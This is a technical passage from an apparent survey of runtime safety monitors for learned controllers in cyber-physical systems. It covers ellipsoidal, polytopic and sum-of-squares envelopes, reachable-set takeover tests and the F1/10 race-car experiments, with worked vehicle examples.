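A split can also lose information about timing. For example, a drone whose eastward and northward motions are independent hits a square obstacle only if it is within the obstacle's eastward and northward ranges at the same moment. Separate calculations for the two directions can show that the drone will inevitably enter both ranges, but not whether it will be in both at once. The monitor must therefore treat the state as unsafe, even if the drone would leave one range seconds before entering the other.

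Some splits overestimate the safe set. Consider a car that must stop before a barrier and also stay in its lane. If the braking and steering calculations each assume the tyres' full grip, their combined safe set includes states from which the car can stop in time or stay in its lane, but not both. A valid split has to reserve part of the grip for each task, which shrinks the envelope again. Bansal and colleagues regard decomposition as a significant advance against the curse of dimensionality, but it works only if the plant has suitable structure.

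V is valid only for the model that produced it, so a wet road or a heavier load requires a new solution. Warm starting, which Wabersich and colleagues list among the remedies, begins the new computation from the old V instead of from V = l. The old V is often close to the new one, so the computation may need far fewer steps.

A warm start gives the exact envelope when the change shrinks the safe set, but the result can be too cautious when the change enlarges it. Suppose rain reduces the vehicle's braking from 5 to 4 m/s². The old V is too high, and the iteration lowers it until the safe distance at 20 m/s has risen from 40 to 50 metres. The intermediate values of V are still too high, so the monitor must not use them. If the road then dries, the old V is too low. In Mitchell and colleagues' form of the equation V can never rise, so the safe distance stays at 50 metres, which is safe but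 10 metres longer than necessary. Only a fresh start from V = l is certain to remove the excess. A warm start also leaves the size of the grid unchanged, so a plant with six state variables still needs 10¹² points.

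## Smaller envelopes that can be certified: ellipsoids, polytopes and polynomials

Locating the viability kernel of a drone with twelve state variables would require a grid of 10²⁴ points. A twelve-dimensional ellipsoid takes only 78 numbers to describe, and a monitor can test whether a state lies inside it with fewer than 200 multiplications. Designers therefore often give up part of the kernel for a set with a simple description. They choose a type of shape, then search for the largest set of that type that they can prove safe under the input limits. If the proof holds, even a small set is safe to use, and its only drawback is that the safety controller sometimes takes over unnecessarily.

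The braking vehicle needs some changes to serve as an example here, because its kernel extends to unlimited distances and an ellipsoid is bounded. Put a second wall behind the vehicle and let it drive in both directions, with equal limits on acceleration and braking. Let x₁ be its position, measured from the midpoint between the walls, and x₂ its velocity. In suitable units the plant becomes

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u, |x₁| ≤ 1, |u| ≤ 1,

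which control engineers call the double integrator. When the vehicle moves to the right, it can stop in time exactly when x₁ ≤ 1 − x₂²/2, and the mirror image of this condition applies when it moves to the left. The kernel is the region between the two parabolas and the walls, with an area of 5.33.

### Ellipsoids

A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity that falls along every trajectory of a controlled plant. The simplest kind is quadratic, V(x) = x′Px, where x′ is the state x written as a row and P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive everywhere except at the origin. Its level sets {x : V(x) ≤ c} are ellipsoids. If V never rises under a controller, each level set is forward-invariant, because a trajectory can leave it only if V increases.

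For a linear plant ẋ = Ax + Bu with the safety controller u = Kx, the rate of change of V is

V̇ = x′[(A + BK)′P + P(A + BK)]x.

Take the double integrator with u = −x₁ − 2x₂. The usual textbook procedure sets the matrix in brackets equal to −Q for some positive definite Q and solves for P. With Q equal to the identity matrix I, the solution is P = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]], so

V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + 0.5x₂² and V̇ = −(x₁² + x₂²).

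Without the wall and input limits, every level set of V would be a valid envelope. On the ellipse V ≤ c, |x₁| reaches √c and |u| reaches 3√c, so the walls allow c up to 1, but the input limit reduces this to 1/9. The resulting ellipse has an area of 0.49, about 9 per cent of the kernel. It excludes some safe states, such as a vehicle parked halfway between the midpoint and a wall.

Most of this loss comes from the choice of Q and of the gain K, and a better choice recovers it.

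| Safety controller | Choice of ellipse | Area | Share of kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −x₁ − 2x₂ | from Q = I | 0.49 | 9% |
| u = −x₁ − 2x₂ | largest for this gain | 1.57 | 29% |
| u = −x₁ − 0.5x₂ | 1.6x₁² + 0.8x₁x₂ + x₂² ≤ 1.44 | 3.77 | 71% |
| best linear gain | largest for any gain | 3.90 | 73% |

The third row is easy to check by hand. Along trajectories, the quadratic function changes at the rate −0.2(2x₁ − x₂)², which is never positive, and the ellipse just touches both the position limit and the input limit. The original gain on speed is four times as large, so the controller reaches the braking limit at much lower speeds. This design cannot cover the last quarter of the kernel because the kernel has sharp corners at full speed next to a wall, where an ellipse does not fit.

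A computer can search over gains and ellipsoids together. The obstacle is that P and K multiply each other in the formula for V̇, which makes a direct search difficult. Replacing them with X = P⁻¹ and Y = KX removes the product. The condition becomes

AX + XA′ + BY + Y′B′ ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. This is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), a constraint on a matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns. For a single actuator, the input limit becomes a second one, [[X, Y′], [Y, u_max²]] ⪰ 0, and position limits take a similar form. The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to √det X, so the computer maximises log det X subject to these constraints. The problem is convex, which means that a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

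*Verified Switched Control System Design*, a 2014 slide deck, summarises how Simplex designers use this calculation. The inputs are A, B and the constraints, and the outputs are the gain K and the matrix P, scaled so that the envelope is x′Px < 1. The slides refer to a 1999 technical report in which Seto and Sha analysed the inverted pendulum. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, engineers have used the method for Simplex systems as complicated as those that automate landing manoeuvres for an F-16.

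Researchers have also applied the method to learned controllers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) pairs a swing-up controller with a safe controller and chooses P to maximise the ellipsoid's volume. The switching rule depends only on the ellipsoid, not on the learned controller's behaviour. The monitor switches to the safe controller as soon as the state leaves the ellipsoid, although strictly speaking the proof no longer covers the state then. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies Lyapunov functions to Simplex designs for plants that jump between several linear models.

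An ellipsoid computed from a linear model is unreliable for a strongly nonlinear plant, and its shape becomes more limiting as the number of variables grows. The largest ellipsoid inside a rectangular box fills 79 per cent of it in two dimensions, 8 per cent in six and 0.03 per cent in twelve. Combining many ellipsoids reduces this loss. *Safety Control Synthesis with Input Limits* (2018) covers the safe region of an inverted pendulum with 50 ellipsoids, each with its own controller. Their union is still control-invariant, because every state in it lies in at least one ellipsoid whose controller can keep it there. In one simulation, the task controller follows a reference that would push the pendulum just past the point of no return. The safety controller applies full deceleration in advance and stops the pendulum inside the safe region.

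### Ellipsoids for plants with disturbances

An ellipsoid that is invariant in calm air may not be invariant in wind. Pordal, Sharifi and BaniAsad (2026), in *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics*, add a disturbance to the plant, ẋ = Ax + Bu + Ed with ‖d‖ ≤ 1, and require the state to move inwards or along the boundary for every permitted d. A sufficient condition is

AX + XA′ + BY + Y′B′ + λX + (1/λ)EE′ ⪯ 0 for some λ > 0.

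The last two terms require the safety controller to pull the state inwards harder than the disturbance can push it outwards. For a fixed λ, a standard matrix identity turns the condition into an LMI, so a solver can still find the gain and the largest ellipsoid together. The designer repeats the calculation for several values of λ and keeps the best result.

Pordal and colleagues apply their method to the attitude of a small quadrotor drone, which has six state variables, three for rotation and three for rotation rates. The equations are nonlinear, so a linear model leaves an error φ. They prove that ‖φ‖ ≤ γ‖ω‖, where ω is the rotation rate and γ depends only on the largest permitted rotation angle. Their formula for γ simplifies to the sine of a quarter of that angle, or 0.26 for a limit of 60 degrees. The bound shrinks to zero as the drone stops rotating. A more common approach is to use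 the worst error over the whole operating region as the bound at every state, even near rest, where the true error is tiny.

The two treatments were compared for 120 combinations of angle limit and rate limit. The new bound produced a valid ellipsoid in all 120 cases, and the cruder one in only 35, all with small limits. Where both worked, the new ellipsoid had a median of 1.49 times the volume of the other, and at most 11.4 times. Because these volumes are six-dimensional, the median ratio corresponds to an average gain of only about 7% along each variable (the sixth root of 1.49 is about 1.07). The main benefit of the new bound is that it makes certification possible at larger angles and rates.

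Simulations of a 28-gram drone show why the calculation should include the input limit. Given a distant goal, the position controller commanded extreme tilts, and without a filter the drone turned upside down. It also turned upside down with a standard filter that enforced the angle limit directly, because the limited torque could not satisfy the filter's condition on 91 per cent of time steps. The ellipsoidal filter, which mixes in the safety controller's command as the state nears the boundary, kept the rotation to about 45 degrees. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since the standard filter's design ignored disturbances.

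The input guarantee also has a gap. The linear calculation omits a gyroscopic effect, which the safety controller cancels with extra torque, and the LMI does not count this torque against the limit. With the paper's figures, the extra torque could reach 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ newton-metres at the highest permitted rotation rate, but the motors can supply only 10⁻⁴. The proof therefore needs a check that the ellipsoid excludes combinations of rates that would require too much torque.

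### Polytopes

Actuator and position limits usually have flat boundaries, which a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces, can match exactly. A polytope is written {x : Hx ≤ g}, with one row of H per face, so the monitor can test a state x with one matrix multiplication and a comparison.

*Monotonicity and Contraction on Polyhedral Cones* (2022) shows that a rectangle, the most obvious polytope, cannot be made invariant for an inverted pendulum. On the edge with the largest angle, any state with a positive angular velocity leaves the rectangle immediately, because no command can change the velocity instantly. A skewed polytope that cuts off the corners where this happens can be invariant, and the paper finds a suitable gain with a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints.

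For the double integrator, the inequalities x₁ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 2, and their mirror images, define a control-invariant polytope with six faces. Under full braking, x₁ + sx₂ changes at the rate x₂ − s, so the vehicle cannot cross a face of this form if its speed there is at most s. The polytope contains 66 per cent of the kernel. A similar polytope with ten faces contains 82 per cent, more than any single ellipse with a linear controller.

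For linear plants in discrete time, a computer can find the faces by the deletion algorithm, working on whole polytopes instead of individual states. The input is the model x⁺ = Ax + Bu, where x⁺ is the next state, and the polytopes of permitted states and commands. Each pass does the following:

1. Write down the inequalities that x and u must satisfy for the next state to lie in the current polytope.
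2. Eliminate u, which leaves the inequalities on x under which a suitable command exists.
3. Add these to the current inequalities and remove the redundant ones.

If a pass changes nothing, the output is the exact kernel of the discrete-time model. The main obstacle is the number of faces. With one actuator, each inequality that involves u bounds it from above or below, and a suitable command exists when every lower bound is at most every upper bound. Ten lower and ten upper bounds therefore produce 100 inequalities on x. Many are redundant, but identifying them takes further linear programs, and the number that remains can grow with every pass. The problem gets worse with more state variables and actuators.

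The iteration may also never end, unlike on a finite grid, because polytopes can keep shrinking by ever smaller amounts. Stopping early is as dangerous here as on the grid, even when the changes look negligible. Suppose the double integrator's controller acts once per time unit. After one pass from |x₁| ≤ 1, the set still includes position −1 with speed 2.5. Full braking from there brings the vehicle to position 1 with speed 1.5 one time unit later, and no command can then keep it from hitting the wall.

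Starting from the inside, with a small polytope that is already control-invariant, avoids this problem. Each pass adds the permitted states from which one command leads into the current set. Every intermediate set is control-invariant, since the plant can return to the previous set and stay there. The designer can therefore stop after any pass and still have a control-invariant set, though a smaller one. *Finding Control Invariant Sets via Lipschitz Constants of Linear Programs* (2024) also begins with a small set, around the equilibrium of a nonlinear pendulum. With 50 control points, the resulting set remained smaller than the kernel that the Hamilton-Jacobi method found on a grid. The paper attributes the difference to Lipschitz constants, which are worst-case bounds on how fast a quantity can change from one state to another.

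### Polynomials

Polynomials allow curved boundaries and nonlinear plants. The braking vehicle's kernel, h = d − v²/10 ≥ 0, has such a boundary. In general, the designer looks for a polynomial h and a controller such that the state is permitted and the command is within its limits wherever h ≥ 0, and h does not decrease where h = 0. Each of these conditions requires some polynomial to be non-negative on some region.

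Deciding whether a polynomial is non-negative is hard in general, but one sufficient condition is easy to check: a sum of squares (SOS) cannot be negative. To prove that p is non-negative wherever g is, it is enough to find a multiplier s such that both s and p − sg are sums of squares. For the vehicle, take p = d, g = h and s = 1. Then

d − h = v²/10 = (v/√10)²,

which proves that every state in the envelope has d ≥ 0. Such an identity is a certificate for all the infinitely many states at once, and anyone can check it without repeating the search that produced it.

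The search uses the same kind of solver as finding an ellipsoid does. A polynomial p is a sum of squares exactly when p = z′Gz for a matrix G with no negative eigenvalue, where z lists all monomials (products of powers of the variables) up to half the degree of p. The table gives the number of monomials in z, which is also the number of rows in G.

| Variables | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
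| 2 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 35 | 70 |
| 6 | 28 | 84 | 210 |
| 12 | 91 | 455 | 1,820 |

At degree 8 in twelve variables, G has about 1.7 million independent entries, which is far fewer than 10²⁴ grid points but still makes a very large problem for such a solver. The designer can raise the degree to get a larger envelope that follows the kernel more closely, but the computation is then less likely to finish.

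The search can fail because the degree was too low, because the polynomial is non-negative but not a sum of squares, or because no invariant set of the required kind exists. The solver does not distinguish these cases. It also works with rounded numbers, so a rigorous proof has to check that small errors in G do not invalidate the identity.

The equations of many machines contain sines and cosines, which are not polynomials. *Convex synthesis and verification of control-Lyapunov and barrier functions with input constraints* handles these terms exactly for a pendulum.

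The 2022 paper treats s = sin θ and c = cos θ as separate variables and adds the constraint s² + c² = 1. The motor can supply 4.6 newton-metres, less than the 4.9 needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, so it cannot lift the pendulum directly to the top. The computation starts from the quadratic function of a conventional linear controller and enlarges the certified region step by step, with the aim of including the state where the pendulum hangs straight down.

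Simplex designers use polynomials of this kind as barrier certificates, functions whose zero level set separates the failure set from the states that a controller can reach. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a barrier certificate to prove that the safety controller is safe, then automatically derives the switching condition from the certificate.

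### Growing a polynomial envelope from the inside

In *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) apply the inside-out approach to polynomials. They start with a small invariant set C and its controller, then look for a larger set from which a new controller can steer the plant into C within a fixed time T. This larger set is a backward reachable set. It need not be invariant by itself, because the plant might leave it on the way to C.

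To rule this out, they search for a polynomial V(t, x), a polynomial controller k(x) and a level γ. At each time t, the states with V(t, x) ≤ γ form one cross-section of a tube. SOS constraints enforce the following conditions:

- under k, the plant stays in the tube, and k respects the input limits there;
- the cross-section at time T lies inside C;
- the cross-section at time 0 contains no failure states and contains C;
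- every later cross-section lies inside the one at time 0.

The last condition makes the cross-section at time 0 invariant. From any state in it, the controller k brings the plant into C while keeping it in the cross-section, and the original controller then keeps the plant in C. This gives a larger envelope and a safety controller that switches between the two control laws.

V and k multiply each other in these constraints, and no substitution like the one for ellipsoids removes the product. Chun and colleagues therefore alternate between two steps. In the first, they fix V and find the controller and the largest feasible γ. In the second, they fix those two and find a new V whose initial cross-section contains the previous one. The envelope never shrinks, but the procedure may stop at a local optimum.

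Their first example is a double integrator with one wall and a maximum deceleration of 1. The polynomial V has degree 6 and the time horizon is two seconds. The initial set requires a distance from the wall of 2.5 at rest and 4 at speed 1, while the kernel requires only 0 and 0.5. The second example is a quadrotor's horizontal motion, which has four state variables. Here V has degree 4 and the horizon is one second. They replace the sine of the roll angle with a cubic polynomial that is accurate to within 0.00001 over the permitted 15 degrees.

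In both examples, they enlarge the envelope further by using the new set as the target of a simulated backup manoeuvre, then compare the result with the envelope built the same way from the original set. They describe the new envelopes as noticeably larger. The unverified controller stays in command longer before the filter intervenes, though only slightly longer in the second example. They report no areas or volumes, although the first example's kernel has a simple formula, which they could have used to calculate how much of the possible gain the method achieves.

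The quadrotor also shows how quickly the computation grows. Although V has degree 4, the condition that keeps the plant in the tube multiplies V's gradient by the dynamics and the controller, which gives a polynomial of degree 8 in five variables, including time. The matrix G for this polynomial can have 126 rows. With twelve state variables and the same degrees, it could have 2,380. For larger plants, Chun and colleagues propose a condition that is stricter than SOS but takes less computation to check. This would again shrink the region that can be certified, but would let the method scale to more dimensions.

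## Checking the next moments of operation with forward reachable sets

A digital monitor reads the plant's state only at intervals, and the learned controller controls the plant between readings, so the monitor has to compute which states the plant could be in at the next decision. The set of these states is a forward reachable set.

### The one-period takeover test

Let T be the time between decisions, x the current state, and A the set of commands that the learned controller might apply before the next decision. Write Reach_t(x, A) for the states in which the plant could be t seconds from now, under any commands from A and any disturbance from W. The monitor lets the learned controller continue only if

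Reach_t(x, A) ∩ F = ∅ for every t from 0 to T, and Reach_T(x, A) ⊆ R.

The learned controller acts for the next period only if no state the plant could reach during the period is a failure and every state it could reach by the end is recoverable. Otherwise, the safety controller acts for that period.

Safety follows by induction if, at every decision, the plant is in R and has not yet failed. This is true at the first decision if the plant starts in R. Suppose it is true at some decision. If the test passes, the first condition rules out a failure before the next decision, and the second ensures that the plant is in R at that moment. If the test does not pass, the safety controller takes over from a state in R, and by the definition of R no failure follows. The plant is then still in R at the next decision, because the safety controller would keep avoiding failure from there. The proof holds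 for any learned controller whose commands lie in A.

The first condition matters because a fast drone could be on one side of a thin pole at one decision and on the other side at the next, and both states could be recoverable even if the path between them hits the pole. Maderbacher and colleagues avoid a separate check by adding a failure mode to the model. The model enters this mode when the predicted plant violates the safety requirement and can never leave it, so a check at the end of the period also detects earlier failures. They also include the safety controller's memory in the prediction, since a controller with internal modes may keep the plant safe in one mode but not in another.

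In practice the monitor uses a certified envelope E in place of R. The same proof works if E is forward-invariant under the safety controller. If E is not forward-invariant, as with the three-second rule d ≥ 3v, the safety controller must keep control until the vehicle is back inside E.

### The vehicle at 20 m/s

Suppose the monitor decides every 0.1 seconds and the learned controller may command any acceleration between −5 and 3 m/s². In the worst case, the vehicle accelerates fully for one period, travelling 20·0.1 + ½·3·0.1² = 2.015 metres and reaching 20.3 m/s. Full braking from that speed takes 20.3²/10 = 41.2 metres, so the safety controller must take over at 43.2 metres instead of 40.

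For a command u that stays constant during the period, the same calculation gives

d ≥ v²/10 + (1 + u/5)(vT + uT²/2).

The second term is the margin the monitor needs because it decides only at intervals. For full acceleration at 20 m/s, this margin is 3.2 metres if the monitor decides every 0.1 seconds and 34.4 metres if it decides every second. These figures assume exact measurements and no delay between decision and braking.

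A monitor that receives the learned controller's next command before the plant does can test that command alone, so A contains a single element.

| Next command | Distance travelled in 0.1 s | Speed afterwards | Distance needed now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full acceleration, +3 m/s² | 2.015 m | 20.3 m/s | 43.2 m |
| Steady speed, 0 | 2.000 m | 20.0 m/s | 42.0 m |
| Gentle braking, −2 m/s² | 1.990 m | 19.8 m/s | 41.2 m |
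| Full braking, −5 m/s² | 1.975 m | 19.5 m/s | 40.0 m |

At 42.5 metres, a monitor that accounts for every possible command takes over, while one that is given the next command lets the vehicle hold its speed for another period. At 40.5 metres, only a command to brake harder than about 3.7 m/s² will pass the check. For a vehicle at steady speed, using the known command reduces the takeover distance by 1.2 metres at this period, and would reduce it by 14.4 metres with a period of one second.

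*Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) describes the best switching logic as predicting the next state from the current command, then checking whether the safety controller can recover from that state. Their slides contrast this with the usual practice for ellipsoids computed offline, where designers calculate the farthest any command could move the plant in one control cycle and put a buffer of that width inside the boundary.

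Because this approach treats the learned controller as a black box, the boundary depends only on the state. Designers can therefore compute it in advance, and the guarantee holds even if the learned controller changes its command in the middle of a period. In the 2011 paper *Sandboxing Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Stanley Bak and three co-authors used the term "sandboxing" for confining an untrusted controller so that the plant stays safe whatever the controller does.

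### Why predicting only the learned controller is unsafe

A safety controller that takes over only when a short simulation of the learned controller ends in a collision can take over too late. Suppose the vehicle is 41 metres from the obstacle, the learned controller holds a steady 20 m/s, and the monitor simulates the next 0.5 seconds. The simulated vehicle travels 10 metres without colliding, but it is then 31 metres from the obstacle and needs 40 metres to stop.

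Repeating the check every 0.1 seconds does not help. The monitor passes the command at 39 metres, 37, and so on down to 11, because the obstacle is still more than 10 metres away. At 9 metres it predicts a collision and brakes, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 17.6 m/s.

A look-ahead of 2.1 seconds would work at this speed, since it covers 42 metres. But stopping distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance covered by the look-ahead grows only in proportion to speed. At 30 m/s, the same look-ahead covers 63 metres, but stopping takes 90 metres. The one-period test avoids this problem because its second condition compares the predicted state with the recoverable set, which accounts for everything that happens later.

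### Bounding the reachable set

For the vehicle, one worst-case command was enough to find the boundary. For most nonlinear plants, nobody can compute the reachable set exactly, so the monitor computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. If this over-approximation passes the test, the true set does too, so the proof still holds. But the over-approximation sometimes fails when the true set would have passed, which makes the monitor more conservative.

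Boxes are the simplest sets for this purpose, with one interval per state variable. The algorithm of Bak and colleagues, which they base on a technique called mixed face lifting, moves the faces of a box outwards as time advances. The designer supplies a function that bounds each variable's rate of change over any given box. The algorithm then repeats these steps until it reaches the end of the look-ahead:

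1. Estimate how far each face could move in the chosen time step, and attach a neighbourhood of that thickness to the face.
2. Bound the rates of change again over each whole neighbourhood. If a neighbourhood turns out to be much too thin, rebuild it.
3. Find the shortest time in which any face could leave its neighbourhood, and move every face by the most it could travel in that time.

Calculating the vehicle's motion in a single step of 0.1 seconds requires using the highest speed, 20.3 m/s, throughout, which gives a travelled distance of 2.03 metres instead of 2.015. Using two steps of 0.05 seconds gives 2.0225 metres, which halves the error.

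Smaller steps do not remove every error. Consider a plant whose state moves in a circle around the origin, as an undamped pendulum's does for small swings in suitable units. After an eighth of a turn, a square of possible states stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide as the square. The algorithm continues from that box, including corners that the plant can never reach, so the next eighth of a turn multiplies the width by 1.41 again. After a full turn, the box is 16 times as wide as the true set, which has returned to its starting position. Engineers call this growth the wrapping effect. Smaller steps make it worse because the algorithm wraps the set more often, and the factor for a full turn rises towards e^(2π), or about 535. Over a tenth of a turn the factor stays below 1.9, so boxes suit short look-aheads.

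Zonotopes avoid much of this growth. A zonotope has a centre c and vectors g₁, …, g_m, called generators, and contains every point c + α₁g₁ + … + α_m g_m with each α between −1 and 1. To follow a linear plant, the computer multiplies the centre and the generators by the same matrix, so a rotated square remains a square of the same size. For the vehicle, if the command is constant within the period, the possible combinations of distance travelled and speed lie on a line segment with centre (1.995, 19.9) and a single generator (0.02, 0.4). A box around this segment also includes combinations that no constant command produces, such as the shortest distance with the highest speed. However, every period's disturbance adds generators, and the computer eventually has to merge them into a simpler set, which reintroduces some error. Nonlinear plants also need a linear model plus a bound on its error.

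Mixed monotonicity allows boxes to be computed with little computation. The vehicle is a simple case, because a higher speed or stronger acceleration now can only lead to a higher speed and a longer distance travelled later. The trajectory under full acceleration therefore bounds all the others, which is why one calculation gave 43.2 metres. In a mixed-monotone plant, some influences raise a variable's rate of change and others lower it. The designer separates the two kinds of influence and simulates a lower and an upper bound together, using the least favourable values of both kinds for each bound. This single simulation has twice as many variables and gives a box that contains the whole reachable set. The wrapping effect remains because the result is still a box, and a poor separation makes the box larger than necessary.

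### Meeting the deadline

The test must return an answer before the next period begins. An anytime algorithm produces a valid answer quickly and improves it while time remains. Bak and colleagues first compute the reachable set with a coarse time step, then repeatedly halve the step and recompute until the deadline. Every pass gives a valid over-approximation, so the learned controller can continue if any pass satisfies the test. If no pass finishes in time, the monitor has to treat the test as failed.

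Such an algorithm uses spare time well, but it does not by itself guarantee how long a pass can take. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* addresses this problem for hard real-time systems, in which engineers must know an upper bound on the worst-case execution time (WCET) of every task. The work-in-progress paper shows that the factor that sets the precision also determines how many times the main loop can run, so a program can choose the precision that fits the time left. The smallest bound on an Infineon XMC4500 microcontroller is 32.9 milliseconds, which would fit into a 100-millisecond period but not a 10-millisecond control cycle.

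### Leaving the ellipsoid and coming back

Real-time reachability can also recover some of the performance lost to a small certified envelope. Simulating the safety controller in advance from every point of a grid would be impractical because the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Bak and colleagues calculate that a grid with 100 values for each of 11 state variables would take 317 million years to simulate at one microsecond per simulation.

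Their solution keeps the LMI ellipsoid but lets the plant leave it. The monitor predicts the reachable set under the learned command for one period, then continues the prediction under the safety controller. The command passes if the whole set returns to the ellipsoid without containing a failure state at any step. The prediction can stop there because the ellipsoid is forward-invariant, so a finite computation is enough to check safety for all future time.

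For the vehicle with comfortable braking at 4 m/s², the certified envelope requires 60 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, although the safety controller can recover from 50. Suppose the vehicle is at 56 metres and the learned controller commands it to hold that speed. One period later it would be at 54 metres, outside the envelope. In the prediction, comfortable braking from there brings the vehicle back inside after about 4.6 seconds, at 1.4 m/s and 4.2 metres from the obstacle, so the command passes. With this check, the safety controller takes over at 52 metres instead of 62. But the prediction has to cover almost five seconds instead of a tenth of a second, so errors have much more time to accumulate.

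The researchers tested the method on an inverted pendulum with four state variables and limited actuator force, the same system that earlier work had used for the LMI design. They divided the state space into points and counted how many each method accepted. The slides give a gain of 227 per cent over the ellipsoid, compared with 247 per cent for the best result that simulation found possible. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) describes the usable region as 227 per cent larger, which would make it 3.27 times the size of the ellipsoid, but the 2016 journal version, which has the same title, describes it as "over twice as large". On either reading, the method accepts more than 90 per cent of the region that was recoverable in simulation. The journal version also reports running the algorithm on ARM processors and Atmel AVR microcontrollers,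 and presents this as the first real-time computation of its kind on embedded hardware.

### A model race car

In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues applied the box algorithm to the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. Four learned controllers steered the car. Two had learned to imitate a path-following program, one from camera images and the other from laser range readings. The other two were trained with the reinforcement learning algorithms Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and Augmented Random Search (ARS). All four were trained in simulation on a track without obstacles. In some tests, the researchers added six traffic cones at random places.

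Twenty times a second, the monitor predicts the car's positions over the next second, assuming the current command stays fixed. It has 25 milliseconds for each prediction, starting with ten time steps and repeatedly halving their length while time permits. If the boxes enclosing the predicted positions still overlap a wall or a cone after this refinement, a safety controller steers the car towards a gap. The researchers chose the one-second look-ahead based on the car's measured stopping times at speeds below 1.5 m/s.

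The table gives the average percentage of time for which the learned controller was in command.

| Learned controller | Simulation with cones, 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | Real car without cones, 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, camera | 78 | 54 | 38 | 12 | 10 |
| Imitation, laser | 83 | 61 | 33 | 24 | 14 |
| SAC | 43 | 13 | 9 | 26 | 10 |
| ARS | 67 | 46 | 27 | 21 | 24 |

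The car collided in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs (6.5 per cent). Of these collisions, 53 occurred at 1.5 m/s with the imitation controllers, and Musau and colleagues eliminated them in later runs by checking further ahead. The design allows such collisions because it checks only whether the current command leads to a crash within one second, not whether the car could still avoid a crash after that. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that the car can therefore enter a state in which every future trajectory ends in a collision. They also chose not to verify the safety controller because they wanted to evaluate reachability as a switching rule.

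The real car had no collisions in 80 runs. This shows only that the collision rate is below about 4 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence by the 3/n rule. The safety controller also drove for roughly three-quarters of the time or more, so these runs tested the gap-following program more than the takeover decision.

The same look-ahead was too conservative on the real track, which was less than a metre wide for most of its length. At 1 m/s, a car that holds its steering angle for a second travels a metre, so the monitor often predicted contact with a wall that the learned controller would have steered away from. Musau and colleagues would prefer to predict the learned controller's future commands as well. For the camera-based network, this would require predicting the images it will receive, which they do not know how to generate usefully.

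The monitor missed few deadlines, even though the software ran on ordinary Linux, which does not enforce them. With a 25-millisecond budget, it missed on average at most 0.07 per cent in any configuration. With 10 milliseconds, it missed between 0.5 and 1.7 per cent. The researchers accepted occasional lateness in exchange for more refinement.

### Extending the recoverable region during operation

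If a vehicle regularly passes through the same states outside its certified envelope, a monitor that discards each prediction has to repeat the same work every time. Maderbacher and colleagues store the result instead. Their monitor begins with a region that they have verified offline, and applies the one-period test with the known next command. When the predicted states fall outside the region, it tries to prove them safe:

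1. Enlarge the predicted set slightly in every direction, so that the result will also cover similar states later.
2. Compute where the safety controller would take this set, one control cycle at a time.
3. If the set meets a failure state, stop and leave the region unchanged.
4. If the set lies entirely within the verified region and the sets already computed, add all the new sets to the region.
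5. If neither happens within a fixed number of cycles, treat the predicted states as unsafe.

The fourth step proves safety for unlimited time. Either the safety controller brings the plant into the old region, where it is known to stay safe, or the plant keeps returning to sets that the computation has already cleared. The new region is therefore closed under the safety controller, as the induction requires. Often a predicted set fits inside several stored boxes combined but not inside any single one. To detect this, the program subtracts the stored boxes from the predicted set one by one and checks whether anything remains.

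The example plant has a single variable x that must stay between −3 and 8. It rises by 2 per cycle in one mode and falls by 1 in the other, and the learned controller tries to keep x as high as possible. The region verified offline is [−1, 2]. When the learned controller first selects an action that would move x from 2 to 4, the program determines that the safety controller would bring x down again, and extends the region to [−1, 4]. The program cannot extend the region to 6, because the safety controller was written so that it would let x keep rising past 8.

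In such cases the program tries to repair the safety controller. It searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the verified region, and checks it with the same reachability analysis. From x = 6, the patch "down, down" brings x to 4. The program adds this patch to the safety controller and extends the region to [−1, 6]. A second repair extends it to [−1, 8]. This requires no knowledge of the learned controller's internal workings.

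Extension enlarges the envelope E towards the recoverable set R, and repair enlarges R towards the viability kernel K. For the vehicle with comfortable braking, extension could reduce the distance needed at 20 m/s from 60 to 50 metres. Reducing it below 50 metres would require a patch that brakes harder than 4 m/s².

The region proven safe grows only where the learned controller's commands would take the system, so fewer new proofs are needed as operation continues. If the computer is too slow to finish a proof within one control cycle, it can run the proof in the background or after the trip. Until the proof is complete, the safety controller takes over whenever the learned controller's command would take the system into the states still being checked.

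## Envelopes defined by a simulated backup manoeuvre

Bak and colleagues' monitor lets a plant leave its certified ellipsoid if a prediction shows that the safety controller would bring it back. The same check can define the envelope itself. A state counts as safe if the backup manoeuvre, simulated from that state, avoids failure and ends within a fixed time in a small set where the safety controller can keep the plant for ever. The monitor does not need to store this envelope or have a formula for it, because it tests only one state at a time.

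### The implicit safe set

The designer supplies a safety controller κ_S, a time limit H, and a small backup set B that contains no failure states and is forward-invariant under κ_S. Let φ_t(x) be the state t seconds after κ_S takes over in state x. Let l be the margin function from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which is negative only in the failure set, and let b be a function that is non-negative exactly in B. The simulation gives one number,

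h(x) = min{ min_{0 ≤ t ≤ H} l(φ_t(x)), b(φ_H(x)) }.

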